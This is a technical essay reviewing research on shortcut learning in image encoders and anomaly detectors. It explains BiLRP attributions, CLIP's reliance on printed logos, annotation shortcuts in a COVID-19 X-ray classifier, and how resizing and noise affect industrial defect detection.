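A linear readout compares a new image with its training examples through the dot product $\Phi(x)\cdot\Phi(x')$. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (Eberle, Büttner and colleagues, 2020) introduced BiLRP, which splits this dot product into contributions from pairs of regions, one from each image.

The idea is easiest to see when the encoder is linear, so that $\Phi(x)=Wx$. Then

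$$\Phi(x)\cdot\Phi(x')=\sum_{i,i'}(W_i\cdot W_{i'})\,x_i\,x'_{i'}$$

where $W_i$ is the column of $W$ that multiplies pixel $i$. Each term belongs to one pixel of the first image and one pixel of the second. It is large when both pixels have large values and the encoder maps them in the same direction.

An encoder with a single output might add twice the strength of a logo to half the strength of a truck. Two pictures that contain both at strength 1 each get an output of 2.5, so their similarity, the product of the two outputs, is 6.25. Most of this comes from the pair of logos, which contributes 4, while the pair of trucks contributes only 0.25. The remaining 2 comes from the mixed pairs, in which the logo's contribution in one picture is multiplied by the truck's in the other.

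A deep network has no fixed matrix $W$, so BiLRP works backwards through the layers. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which explains a single output. LRP divides the output's value among the neurons in the layer below, roughly in proportion to what each one contributed, and repeats this until it reaches the pixels. BiLRP applies LRP to every component $\Phi_k$ of the representation, once for each image, and combines the results:

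$$\mathrm{BiLRP}(x,x')=\sum_k\mathrm{LRP}(\Phi_k(x))\otimes\mathrm{LRP}(\Phi_k(x'))$$

The symbol $\otimes$ stands for a table of products, in which every pixel's share in the first image is multiplied by every pixel's share in the second. For component $k$, the shares add up to $\Phi_k(x)$ in one image and $\Phi_k(x')$ in the other, so the full table, summed over all components, adds up to the similarity. Eberle and colleagues prove this for ReLU networks without bias terms. Kauffmann and colleagues studied versions of ResNet-50, which has bias terms in its normalisation layers, so the contributions they computed need not add up exactly. Because two images of 224 × 224 pixels form about 2.5 billion pairs of pixels, they added up the contributions within patches and left out the pairs of patches that contributed almost nothing.

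To check BiLRP against a known answer, Eberle and colleagues wrote a rule that counts the matches between two sequences of six digits. They trained a small network to reproduce the rule almost perfectly, so a correct explanation of its output had to connect only the matching digits. BiLRP came closer to this than three simpler methods. The best of those, which multiplies the inputs by the second derivatives of the similarity, also found the matches but added spurious negative contributions.

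They ran a more realistic test on VGG-16, a much deeper image classifier. When they compared faces in the network's last feature layer, BiLRP attributed the similarity to little more than the eyes or the nose. In a middle layer, it attributed the similarity to more of the face. They suspected that the last layer had lost much of what distinguishes one person from another, so they tested this by fitting linear classifiers to both layers. On a set of 605 people, accuracy was 62% from the middle layer and 19% from the last, which confirmed the weakness they had suspected from the BiLRP explanations.

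### What the encoders match

Kauffmann and colleagues looked at pairs of images from the same class. In two ImageNet pictures of garbage trucks, both with a logo in the lower left corner, CLIP's similarity came largely from the logos, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins matched the trucks. In photographs of people holding up a fish, all three encoders matched the people and hardly responded to the fish. CLIP matched mainly faces, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins matched mainly bodies. PubMedCLIP represented X-rays of COVID-19 patients as similar because of text-like annotations in both images.

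For comparison, the team included a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's labels. It mostly matched the fish and the trucks, but it also matched the wheels of one truck to the roof of another. They interpret this as a sign that the model had become too specialised in telling classes apart to distinguish the parts of an object.

Supervised encoders can also match images on irrelevant features. Eberle and colleagues found that, with VGG-16, part of the similarity between frames of a football video came from a corner flag behind the player. In a golf video, a small red object in the grass contributed to the similarity in the same way. Someone who saw only the high similarity scores might have concluded that the network recognised a player in different poses.

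Kauffmann and colleagues also used t-SNE, which draws a flat map of a dataset and places images with similar representations close together. They added a logo to copies of the truck pictures, and on CLIP's map the copies formed clusters separate from the originals. The logo made little difference on the other encoders' maps. PubMedCLIP's map grouped X-rays more by the dataset they came from than by whether the patient had COVID-19.

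On the fish maps, photographs with people lay close together for every encoder, including the supervised one. This is weak evidence of a shortcut, because people appear mostly with certain species, so an encoder that grouped photographs purely by species would produce a similar map.

The BiLRP results cover a selection of image pairs, so they don't show how often an encoder relies on a logo or a face. Heatmaps can also mislead. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) built models that verifiably relied on planted artefacts and tested whether three kinds of explanation would reveal the artefacts to someone who didn't know what to look for. The explanations were ineffective, especially for artefacts that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Feature attribution, the family of methods that includes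 LRP, also sometimes indicated that a model relied on an artefact when it did not. A logo is easy to spot in a heatmap, but confirming that a classifier relies on it requires changing the image and measuring how the output changes.

### How a linear readout inherits a preference

Suppose an encoder represents the core feature weakly, with one component equal to +0.1 for one class and −0.1 for the other, and the shortcut strongly, with a second component equal to +1 or −1. If two images agree on both features, the core feature contributes 0.01 to the dot product of their representations and the shortcut contributes 1. A readout therefore starts from comparisons in which the core feature has little effect.

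The readout can compensate by giving the core feature a larger weight. Moving the output by 1 takes a weight of 10 on the core feature but only 1 on the shortcut. Developers usually penalise large weights, most often by the sum of their squares, to keep a classifier from fitting noise. The penalty for using the core feature is therefore 100 times the penalty for using the shortcut.

This can outweigh the fact that the shortcut is less reliable. Suppose the core always agrees with the label, the shortcut agrees with it in 90% of the labelled examples, and the readout minimises the mean squared error plus $\tau$ times the sum of squared weights. Solving for the best weights gives these outputs for an image whose correct output is +1:

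| Core amplitude | Penalty $\tau$ | Core's contribution | Size of shortcut's contribution | Output when the shortcut misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.70 | −0.66 (wrong) |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.14 | +0.67 (right) |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.78 | 0.17 | +0.61 (right) |

The representation contains the same information in all three rows, and the labelled data are the same. In the second row, the encoder represents the core as strongly as the shortcut, and the readout relies mostly on the core. In the third row, the core is faint again, but the readout recovers it because the penalty is weak. The readout therefore inherits the shortcut only when the encoder makes the core faint and the fitting method avoids large weights.

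Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, put this argument in general form. They rescale every direction of the representation to have a variance of one and write $v_j$ for the readout's weight on direction $j$ after rescaling. If $\lambda_j$ was the direction's original variance, the penalty becomes

$$\tau\sum_j\frac{v_j^2}{\lambda_j}$$

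With variances of 0.01 for the core and 1 for the shortcut, this gives the same ratio of 100 to 1. Fitting the classifier to the rescaled, or whitened, data with an ordinary penalty removes the division by $\lambda_j$ and therefore the preference. One simulation used 1,000 training examples and a shortcut that was five times as strong as the core and agreed with the label 90% of the time. Logistic regression relied on the shortcut more without whitening than with it. With whitening, worst-group accuracy was nearly perfect as long as there were fewer noise dimensions than examples. Whitening changed only the scale of the directions and the correlations between them, so this result supports the view that scale causes the preference.

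Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that dropping the penalty does not remove the problem. When a linear classifier can separate the classes, gradient descent on the standard logistic loss tends towards the separating solution with the smallest weights, even without a penalty on large ones. They gave such a classifier a core feature that always matched the label and a shortcut ten times as strong that matched it 90% of the time. They added 298 dimensions of random noise and trained on 1,000 examples. The classifier got every training example right, but its accuracy was below 40% on test data in which the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time.

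The classifier reached perfect training accuracy by using the shortcut for the 90% of examples where it worked and fitting the noise in each remaining example. This combination takes smaller weights than using the core feature. A readout may therefore be right on every labelled example, including those where the shortcut misleads, and still rely on the shortcut. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) adds that linear networks also learn shortcuts when they minimise squared error, so the logistic loss's tendency towards small weights can't be the only cause.

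In this account, part of the bias comes from a supervised learner. The encoder's training determines how strongly each feature appears in the representation, but the method of fitting the readout penalises the weaker features.

### Trucks with logos and fish with people

Kauffmann and colleagues fitted linear readouts to the frozen encoders, one for eight classes of truck and one for sixteen classes of fish. They then tested the truck classifiers on the same 400 test pictures after inserting a logo like the one in the garbage truck pictures. For fish, they used an object detector to separate the photographs with people from those without. Some classes had more photographs with people than others, so they gave less weight to any class with more than ten such photographs.

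| Encoder | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo added | Fish, original | Fish with people | Fish without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% | 82.5% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% | 78.4% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% | 81.1% |
| Supervised | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% | 81.9% |

(The text of their supplement gives different accuracies for the original trucks and calls CLIP the worst performer once the logo is added. The tables show it in second place.)

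The truck result is the clearest in the study because the photographs stay the same and only the logo changes. CLIP's readout got 18 fewer pictures right with the logo, and no other readout lost more than three. As expected, 43 of its 78 errors on pictures with the logo (55.1%) were misclassifications as garbage trucks, compared with less than 15% of errors for the other encoders. Removing text-responsive channels from CLIP restored most of the lost accuracy, which is further evidence that the logo caused the errors.

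This also meets the test for inheritance. All four readouts were trained on the same labelled trucks, in which the logo goes with one class, but whether a readout failed depended on its encoder. The labelled data are still part of the cause, because CLIP's readout learned the association between logos and garbage trucks from them. Earlier work also found this reliance on logos in supervised learning, according to a footnote in Kauffmann and colleagues, although their own supervised baseline was almost unaffected.

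The fish results are harder to interpret. Every encoder scored lower on both groups of photographs than on the original test set. If the groups were simply two halves of the test set, overall accuracy would lie between the accuracies of the two groups, so the class weights must explain part of the drop. The weights give more influence to species that people rarely hold up for a photograph, and a person in the picture would mislead a classifier about these species. But some of them may also just be harder to recognise.

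The presence of people does not seem to be the main reason SimCLR's accuracy fell. It dropped from 82.2% to 78.6% on photographs with people, but was almost the same, 78.4%, on photographs without them. CLIP and the supervised network did slightly better with people than without. Only Barlow Twins did clearly worse with people, at 75.6% against 81.1% without.

The samples are also small. The photographs with people cover sixteen classes with at most ten effective examples each, so they count as no more than 160 examples. At that size, an accuracy of around 80% has a standard error of about three points, and Kauffmann and colleagues report no error bars. SimCLR's drop of 3.6 points could be mostly chance. Barlow Twins' drop of 7.5 points is harder to attribute to chance, particularly since the supervised network lost only 2.0 points on the same photographs.

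The pattern of errors somewhat supports the shortcut explanation. Six species, including tench and coho salmon, appear with people most often. When SimCLR and Barlow Twins misclassified photographs with people, the wrong label was one of these six more than 70% of the time, compared with 55.4% for the supervised network. Because the supervised network also made most of its errors this way, the gap between the networks matters more than the 70% figure.

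The supervised network also had an advantage because its original training included labels for all sixteen fish, so it was trained directly to tell species such as tench and coho apart. Its better result shows that a ResNet-50 can learn to attend to fish when the labels require it, but not that supervised training on other labels would have produced a better encoder for fish.

The accuracies also limit what one can conclude from the heatmaps. Kauffmann and colleagues describe the unsupervised encoders as unresponsive to fish features, but the encoders' readouts identified 78% to 83% of the fish in photographs without people, compared with about 6% for guessing among sixteen classes. Backgrounds may have helped, but they are unlikely to explain all of this accuracy. These representations probably do contain the fish, but faintly compared with the people, as in the example with amplitudes of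 0.1 and 1. CLIP's heatmaps focused on faces, yet its accuracy fell by only 2.7 points, close to the supervised network's drop of 2.0.

### False alarms in a COVID-19 classifier

For the medical case, Kauffmann and colleagues imitated the early pandemic, when X-rays of COVID-19 patients were scarce. They combined two public collections. One, from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), comes from a single hospital and dates from 1992 to 2015, so none of its patients had COVID-19. The other, hosted on GitHub, brings together images from many sources, some with COVID-19 and some without. The team fitted a linear support vector machine to PubMedCLIP's representations of these X-rays:

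| | COVID-19, GitHub | No COVID-19, GitHub | No COVID-19, NIH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 272 | 168 | 2,552 |
| Test images | 70 | 25 | 45 |
| False alarms in the test | – | 10 | 0 |

Accuracy averaged over the two classes was 88.6%. All ten false alarms came from GitHub images, where the false-alarm rate was 40%, so the overall rate depends on the share of healthy cases that resemble GitHub's. In the test set that share is 25/70, or about 36%, which gives an overall rate of 14%. In the training set it is only 6%, and a test with that mixture would be expected to give a rate of about 2.5%. If a clinic's healthy patients all resembled GitHub's, the rate would be 40%. Kauffmann and colleagues consider this last case closer to real conditions because the GitHub images are more varied. With only 25 such images, though, the true rate for GitHub images could plausibly be anywhere from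 about 23% to 59%.

They applied LRP to the classifier to find out why the false alarms came from one source. The NIH images have similar annotations in similar places, and the classifier treated marks in the upper right corner as evidence against COVID-19. Healthy cases from GitHub have different annotations, so they lack the feature the classifier had learned to associate with health, and it often classified them as COVID-19.

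The fitting method may have contributed. The best settings in validation included $C=0.01$. In a support vector machine, $C$ multiplies the penalty for errors on the training examples, so a low value makes the penalty on large weights comparatively strong. Its strength in practice depends on the scale of PubMedCLIP's representation.

The X-ray experiment is weaker evidence for inheritance than the truck experiment. Every COVID-19 image came from GitHub and 94% of the healthy training images came from the NIH, so a classifier could label nearly all of the training set correctly by recognising the source. Almost any learner would be likely to use that shortcut. Kauffmann and colleagues did not fit the same classifier to another encoder or train a supervised network for comparison, so one can't tell how many of the ten false alarms a different encoder would have avoided. They also didn't erase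 the annotations and classify the X-rays again, so other differences between the collections, such as contrast or framing, may account for some of the errors.

According to BIFOLD, PubMedCLIP inherited its reliance on text from CLIP. This is plausible because CLIP matches logos and PubMedCLIP started from CLIP's weights, but further training on radiology captions could have led to the same reliance.

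### Cropping, captions and training data

Kauffmann and colleagues attribute the preference for bodies in SimCLR and Barlow Twins to random cropping. A person in the centre of a photograph is likely to appear in two random crops, so features of the person are enough to match the crops. A logo in the corner often falls outside a crop, which would explain why the same encoders ignore it. This fits the digit experiments, in which a digit copied across the image suppressed the object but a single digit did not. The team did not test this explanation by training an encoder without cropping; they used encoders that were already trained. Comparing SimCLR with Barlow Twins can't test it either, because both use crops.

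Their explanation for CLIP, which they also base on how the training task works, is that text and faces help to match an image with its caption. Comparing CLIP with SimCLR doesn't isolate the effect of captions because developers usually train the two on different datasets, as *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?* (2022) points out.

In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) varied the training data but kept the learner the same. They examined LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion image-text pairs from the web, and found printed text in 54.6% of the images. About 15% of all caption words appeared in the picture, or 30% if near matches count. They then trained small CLIP models on three million pairs each and tested how well they classified ImageNet photographs given only the class names. With a ResNet-50 encoder, accuracy was 20.4% when the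 pairs were chosen at random, 19.3% when every image contained text but no caption repeated any of it, and 3.1% when at least 30% of each caption's words also appeared in the image. Printed text did little harm unless the captions repeated it, as one would expect if caption matching creates the preference for text.

They also trained a larger model on about 107 million pairs after removing every image in which they detected text. To measure how strongly each model matched text, they showed it single words printed on a blank background and computed the similarity between the picture and the word:

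| Model | Training pairs | Similarity to the printed word | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, trained on LAION-2B | 2 billion | 0.368 | 66.6% |
| OpenAI's CLIP | 400 million | 0.317 | 63.3% |
| CLIP trained on unfiltered web data | 128 million | 0.268 | 17.6% |
| CLIP trained without text in images | 107 million | 0.163 | 52.6% |

The model trained on images without printed text matched printed words far less strongly. Its smaller training set doesn't seem to be the reason, because a model with only slightly more data, and much lower ImageNet accuracy, still scored 0.268. Cleaning the data therefore made the preference much weaker while the objective stayed the same, which counts against the view that such shortcuts depend mainly on the learner. The effects of the data and the learner are also hard to separate, because the creators of LAION-2B used OpenAI's CLIP to select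 its image-caption pairs. When Lin and colleagues erased the printed text from images, CLIP's score for how well image and caption matched fell from 0.336 to 0.297, whereas erasing random areas lowered it only to 0.326. Selecting pairs by this score favours images whose captions repeat their printed text, so CLIP's preference helped shape the training data for later models.

*Data or Language Supervision* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides the comparison that best isolates the effect of the learner. The team trained CLIP and DINO, a self-supervised method that uses images alone, on the same ten million images, with the same vision transformer and number of passes through the data. Linear classifiers on the two encoders had almost the same ImageNet accuracy, 65.8% for CLIP and 66.4% for DINO. The team then compared how the encoders represented images that each showed a different letter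 or digit. The average similarity between these representations was 0.877 for DINO and 0.713 for CLIP, so CLIP distinguished the characters more sharply. For images of simple patterns such as grids and dots, DINO's average was slightly lower, at 0.478 compared with 0.497 for CLIP, so CLIP doesn't simply spread all images further apart.

The difference also affected a downstream system. Liu and colleagues connected each encoder to a language model and tested the combined system on questions about pictures. On two benchmarks that require reading text in images, accuracy was 47.5% with CLIP and 40.0% with DINO. With a different language model, the gap shrank from 7.5 points to 3.8. On questions about documents and charts, which also contain text, the two encoders were about equal.

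With the images and architecture fixed, the training method thus changed how strongly the encoder represented text. The experiment doesn't fully isolate the training method, since CLIP also received captions, which DINO never saw. This is unavoidable with caption matching, because captions are part of the objective. The experiment also doesn't show that CLIP's sensitivity to text leads to errors like those on the garbage trucks. Liu and colleagues measured this sensitivity mainly on tasks that called for reading the text.

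## Anomaly detectors: a preference visible in the formula

Researchers needed heatmaps and altered photographs to discover that CLIP matches images by printed text. With D2Neighbors, the anomaly detector that Kauffmann and colleagues built, the preference is visible in the formula. The detector compares pixels directly and has no trained weights, so neither augmentations nor an optimiser can affect which features matter.

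### Every frequency counts equally

Written out in full, the soft minimum that D2Neighbors uses as its score is

$$o(x)=-\frac1\gamma\log\Big(\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{-\gamma\|x-u_j\|^2}\Big)$$

where $u_1,\dots,u_N$ are the stored good images. A large $\gamma$ makes the score depend almost entirely on the closest stored images, and a small $\gamma$ brings it near the average distance. Kauffmann and colleagues chose $\gamma$ so that about a quarter of the stored images effectively contribute.

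To see what the squared distance measures, they used the discrete cosine transform, which describes an image as a mixture of fixed wave patterns, from an even tone to stripes one pixel wide. The patterns $v_k$ have length one and are perpendicular to each other, so

$$\|x-u\|^2=\sum_k\big(v_k\cdot(x-u)\big)^2$$

Suppose two images have two pixels each and differ by 3 in the first pixel and by 1 in the second. The squared distance between them is $9+1=10$. The difference can also be split into two patterns, an even tone, $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, and an alternation, $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$. Its components along these patterns are $4/\sqrt2$ and $2/\sqrt2$, whose squares, 8 and 2, also add up to 10.

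Every frequency has the same weight in this sum. A 224 × 224 image has 50,176 patterns per colour channel, and only 3,136 of them, about 6%, stay below a quarter of the highest frequency in both directions. If two images differ by noise that is equally strong at all frequencies, the finer patterns account for about 94% of the distance. A crack adds to the same sum, with no more weight than grain. Storing more normal images would hardly help if each image has its own random noise, because even the closest stored image would differ from a new one by the noise in both.

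### Missing defects in cleaner images

In an invented example, noise adds 400 to the score of every image and a defect adds 100. A good image scores 400 and a defective one 500, so a threshold of 450 separates them. Then a change in software smooths the images and removes the noise. The good image now scores 0 and the defective one 100, and the detector misses the defect. (In practice the stored images would keep their noise, so the scores would not fall as far, but a fall of just over 50 is enough.)

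Kauffmann and colleagues used LRP to look for this weakness. They put the cosine transform and its inverse in front of the detector, which leaves the score unchanged but lets LRP divide it among frequencies as well as pixels. Most of the score came from pixels that contained the defect, but a noticeable part came from the background. The defects appeared mainly at middle frequencies. At high frequencies, the detector responded to the stripes in wood, specks on pills and the individual hairs of a toothbrush.

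These explanations show what makes up a score, which can differ from what separates defective images from good ones. In the invented example, noise accounts for 80% of the defective image's score but contributes nothing to the difference of 100. The team averaged its frequency explanations over defective images only. Subtracting the average for good images would show more directly which frequencies the detector uses to tell the two kinds of image apart.

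### Changing how the images are resized

The MVTec AD benchmark contains images of 15 kinds of product. Kauffmann and colleagues kept the five on which D2Neighbors reached an F1 score of about 0.9 or more: bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood. F1 combines precision (the share of alarms that are real defects) and recall (the share of defects that raise an alarm).

The detectors were built on images shrunk with nearest-neighbour resizing, which copies one original pixel for each new pixel and drops the rest. This turns fine texture into noise. When the resizing was then changed to a method that averages neighbouring pixels, the images were cleaner, but D2Neighbors' F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.80, and the share of defects it missed rose from 4% to 26%.

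The team also tried other ways of measuring distance. The $\ell_1$ version adds up the absolute pixel differences, the standard $\ell_2$ version their squares, and the $\ell_4$ version their fourth powers. The last two columns show F1 for detectors with a built-in blur:

| Detector | Original resizing | New resizing | With blur, original | With blur, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D2Neighbors, $\ell_1$ | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
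| D2Neighbors, $\ell_2$ | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| D2Neighbors, $\ell_4$ | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The order of the first three rows makes sense, because higher powers shrink small differences. Suppose a defect changes 100 pixels by 1 each, and noise changes 50,000 pixels by 0.1 each. The defect contributes 100 under every version. The noise contributes 5,000 under $\ell_1$, 500 under $\ell_2$ and only 5 under $\ell_4$. On capsules, which lie on a rough surface, F1 fell from 0.91 to 0.45 with $\ell_1$ but only from 0.90 to 0.88 with $\ell_4$. But after the change, the $\ell_4$ version did worse than the $\ell_2$ version on bottles, pills and toothbrushes.

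PatchCore compares features from a WideResNet50 pretrained on ImageNet's labels, so its drop in F1 isn't evidence about encoders trained without labels. About three quarters of the drop came from toothbrushes, where F1 fell from 0.89 to 0.64. Kauffmann and colleagues suggest that the defects, which are thin bent hairs, were too faint after smoothing to get through the network. They also argue that supervised networks learn to filter out high frequencies, while anomaly detectors lack such a filter. PatchCore's smaller drop fits that argument, although its supervised network didn't prevent the drop entirely.

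### Building in a blur

The remedy is an 11 × 11 Gaussian blur at the detector's input. Ignoring the edges of the image, a blur multiplies the component along $v_k$ by a factor $g_k$, so the squared distance becomes

$$\sum_k g_k^2\,\big(v_k\cdot(x-u)\big)^2$$

with $g_k$ near 1 for coarse patterns and near 0 for fine ones. The team added the blur before building the detectors, so it also applied to the stored images. F1 under the new resizing then rose to between 0.92 and 0.96, and no detector lost more than a point when the resizing changed.

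This is a strong result for such a simple change, but the blur suits this particular shift. The new resizing method alters mostly fine detail, which the blur removes under both methods, so the detector receives nearly the same input. A change in lighting also affects coarse patterns, which the blur would not remove. The blur could also erase hairline defects. Under the original resizing, it lowered PatchCore's F1 on wood from 0.98 to 0.95. *NFAD* (2026) describes a more general repair. It estimates the directions in which a detector's features move when the imaging conditions change but the content doesn't, and removes those directions without retraining the detector.

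The blur also makes it hard to say whether the learner or the data was at fault. It changes the learner's inductive bias because it is a layer of the detector, but it would count as data cleaning if engineers applied it to every image beforehand.

### Would a new threshold have been enough?

In the invented example, lowering the threshold to 50 would fix the detector completely. The noise is also not a shortcut, because it is the same in good and defective images.

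Kauffmann and colleagues don't report whether a new threshold would have restored the F1 scores. They mention updating downstream models as an alternative to their remedy, but object that developers would have to repeat this for each new task. That objection is stronger for an encoder with many readouts than for a factory detector with one threshold per product.

AUROC would help to settle the matter because it doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen defective image scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing gives 50%, and lowering all scores by the same amount doesn't change it. The resizing experiment comes with no AUROC figures, and F1 can fall even when the ranking improves. If the noise contribution in the example follows a bell curve across images, with an average of 400 and a standard deviation of 100, the AUROC is 76%. Smoothing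 that cuts every noise contribution to a tenth raises the AUROC to almost 100%, but with the threshold still at 450, the detector misses practically every defect.

The results with the blur suggest that the noise did vary in this way. Under the original resizing, where there was no shift, the blur raised F1 from 0.92 to 0.97 for PatchCore and from 0.92 to 0.94 for D2Neighbors. If fine detail had raised all anomaly scores equally, removing it should not have changed F1.

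Precision barely moved, from about 88% to 87%, as estimated roughly from F1 scores and miss rates averaged over five categories. If a detector ranks images well, a general fall in scores should remove false alarms before it removes many correct detections, so precision should have risen. The ranking was probably weak in some categories, before or after the change.

F1 also depends heavily on the share of test images that are defective, $\pi$. A detector that flags everything gets an F1 of $2\pi/(1+\pi)$, which is 0.91 when 83% of the images are defective. D2Neighbors scored 0.91 on capsules. In their earlier study of anomaly detectors, Kauffmann and colleagues reported an AUROC of only 56.2% on capsules for a very similar detector. The high F1 on capsules may therefore mostly reflect the high share of defective images in the test set. If so, a threshold low enough to flag every capsule would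 restore the F1, but the detector would be useless in a factory.

Resetting a threshold requires only good images from the new conditions. If engineers score $n$ independent good images and set the threshold at the highest score, the chance that the true false-alarm rate exceeds $\alpha$ is $(1-\alpha)^n$. To be 95% confident that the rate is at most 10%, they need 29 images, and for a rate of at most 1%, they need 299. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) recommends thresholds based on ranked scores like this, but warns that they are valid only while the scoring pipeline stays fixed. Changing the resizing method breaks that condition. Such a threshold also doesn't limit the number of missed defects.

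### Scoring explanations against marked defects

The 2020 study tried to measure how far detectors rely on the wrong pixels. It compared three detectors on MVTec and on MNIST-C, a set of handwritten digits with 15 kinds of artificial corruption:

- Kernel density estimation (KDE) uses almost the same soft minimum as D2Neighbors.
- An autoencoder uses its reconstruction error as the score.
- A deep one-class model takes features from a pretrained network, rescales them and measures their distance from the origin. For MVTec the network was VGG-16.

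For both datasets, Kauffmann and colleagues knew which pixels were anomalous. They defined a Clever Hans score as the AUROC minus the cosine similarity between the heatmap and the marked defect, both in per cent. A detector gets a high score if it ranks images well while its heatmap points elsewhere. The table shows each detector's average AUROC on MVTec, calculated from the published results, and the category where its Clever Hans score was highest:

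| Detector | Average AUROC | Category | AUROC there | Heatmap similarity | Clever Hans score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDE | 63.6% | Wood | 94.7% | 32.1% | 62.6 |
| Autoencoder | 63.1% | Bottle | 95.0% | 25.9% | 69.1 |
| Deep one-class | 87.9% | Toothbrush | 96.4% | 20.4% | 76.0 |

The study explains these failures by the structure of each detector. In an image with many pixels, the distances to different stored images are all nearly the same. Kauffmann and colleagues expand the KDE score around the average distance and find that it is approximately

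$$o(x)\approx\|x-\bar x\|^2+\text{constant}$$

where $\bar x$ is the average training image. Wood stripes that don't line up with the average count as anomalous, and in the heatmaps they drowned out small holes in the wood. The autoencoder could reproduce a large contamination in the middle of a bottle more easily than some normal details around it, so most of its error came from those details. The deep model responded more to the edge of a zipper's fabric than to the gap in the zipper, presumably because its feature extractor had compressed the relevant information.

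The Clever Hans score also has weaknesses. A heatmap that lies entirely inside the defect can have low similarity to it. If the heatmap evenly covers 25 of 100 marked pixels, the cosine similarity is 0.5, and a perfect detector with that heatmap gets a Clever Hans score of 50. The heatmaps also explain the detector's whole anomaly score, including any part that good images share. Finally, a worse detector with the same heatmaps gets a lower, and therefore better, Clever Hans score, because the score rises with AUROC.

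Kauffmann and colleagues' remedy was to combine the three detectors by standardising each detector's scores on the training images and averaging them. On MVTec, the combination had a lower AUROC than the deep model but also a lower Clever Hans score, and they ranked it first overall. Given the weakness just described, some of the improvement in the Clever Hans score may come from the lower AUROC. The combined detector's heatmaps covered more kinds of features and overlapped the defects more often. The team expected this to make the detector generalise better but did not test it under changed conditions.

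### Later tests of industrial detectors

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 report AUROC before and after a change in the images. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025) tested six detectors under artificial changes such as noise, blur and colour shifts, and on AeBAD, a dataset with real changes of background, lighting and camera angle. De Santis, Leo and Brambilla (2026), in *Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability*, ran PatchCore on features from DINOv3, a self-supervised encoder. They used artificial corruptions and RobustAD, another dataset with real changes. PatchCore's results were:

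| Study | Images | Change | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* | Other industrial datasets | Artificial | 91.6% | 74.4% |
| *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* | AeBAD | Real | 71.9% | 70.3% |
| De Santis and colleagues | MVTec AD | Artificial | 98.6% | 93.1% |
| De Santis and colleagues | RobustAD, three categories | Real | 87.5% | 60.7% |
| De Santis and colleagues | RobustAD, circuit boards only | Real | 89.3% | 39.4% |

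The circuit boards are the clearest case in which the threshold is not the only problem. An AUROC of 39.4% means good boards usually scored higher than defective ones, so no single threshold would make the detector useful. Separate thresholds for each imaging condition might still help if the changed images mix several conditions that raise the scores by different amounts.

MVTec AD 2, a newer benchmark introduced in *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025), shows each object under several kinds of lighting, so it can be used to examine this. *SuperAD* (2025) reports that MSFlow, an older detector, lost 51.1% on a measure of how well it locates defects when the test images mixed lighting conditions. *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) instead compared good and defective images within each lighting condition. In three of the changed conditions, the AUROC of one version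 of the INP-Former detector fell by 0.2, 5.1 and 6.7 points relative to regular lighting, and another version's fell by 0.2, 1.7 and 2.5 points. The ranking of whole images thus held up fairly well. A factory that knows its current lighting could recover much of the performance with a suitable threshold, at least for deciding which items to reject. Locating defects was less robust, and the second version lost 9.3 points on the localization measure in one condition.

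Comparing scores across benchmarks is unreliable. *SPARC* (2026) cites an AUROC for PatchCore of 99.1% on MVTec AD and 71.0% on AeBAD, and cautions that such gaps mix the effect of a shift with the difficulty of the images. In *Beyond Academic Benchmarks*, PatchCore scored 71.9% on AeBAD before any shift, which suggests that difficulty explains most of that gap. Artificial changes are also a poor guide to real ones. They lowered PatchCore's score far more than the real changes in AeBAD did, but far less than those in RobustAD. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) repeats a warning from the RobustAD paper that robustness to artificial shifts may not carry over to real ones.

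Smoothing seems to be one of the milder changes. *Robust Distribution Alignment for Industrial Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shift* (2025) adapted a detector using a fifth of the corrupted MVTec images and measured an AUROC of 96.6% under defocus blur but 87.9% under Gaussian noise. This is some reason to think a detector can still rank images well after smoothing, which the threshold explanation of the resizing test requires. However, D2Neighbors and unadapted detectors may behave differently.

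*Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) replaced the plain backgrounds in MVTec with random textures. Popular detectors' performance fell by 1.7 to 16 points, and some detectors changed rank. Like the grain in D2Neighbors' images, the textures carry no information about defects but still affect the scores.

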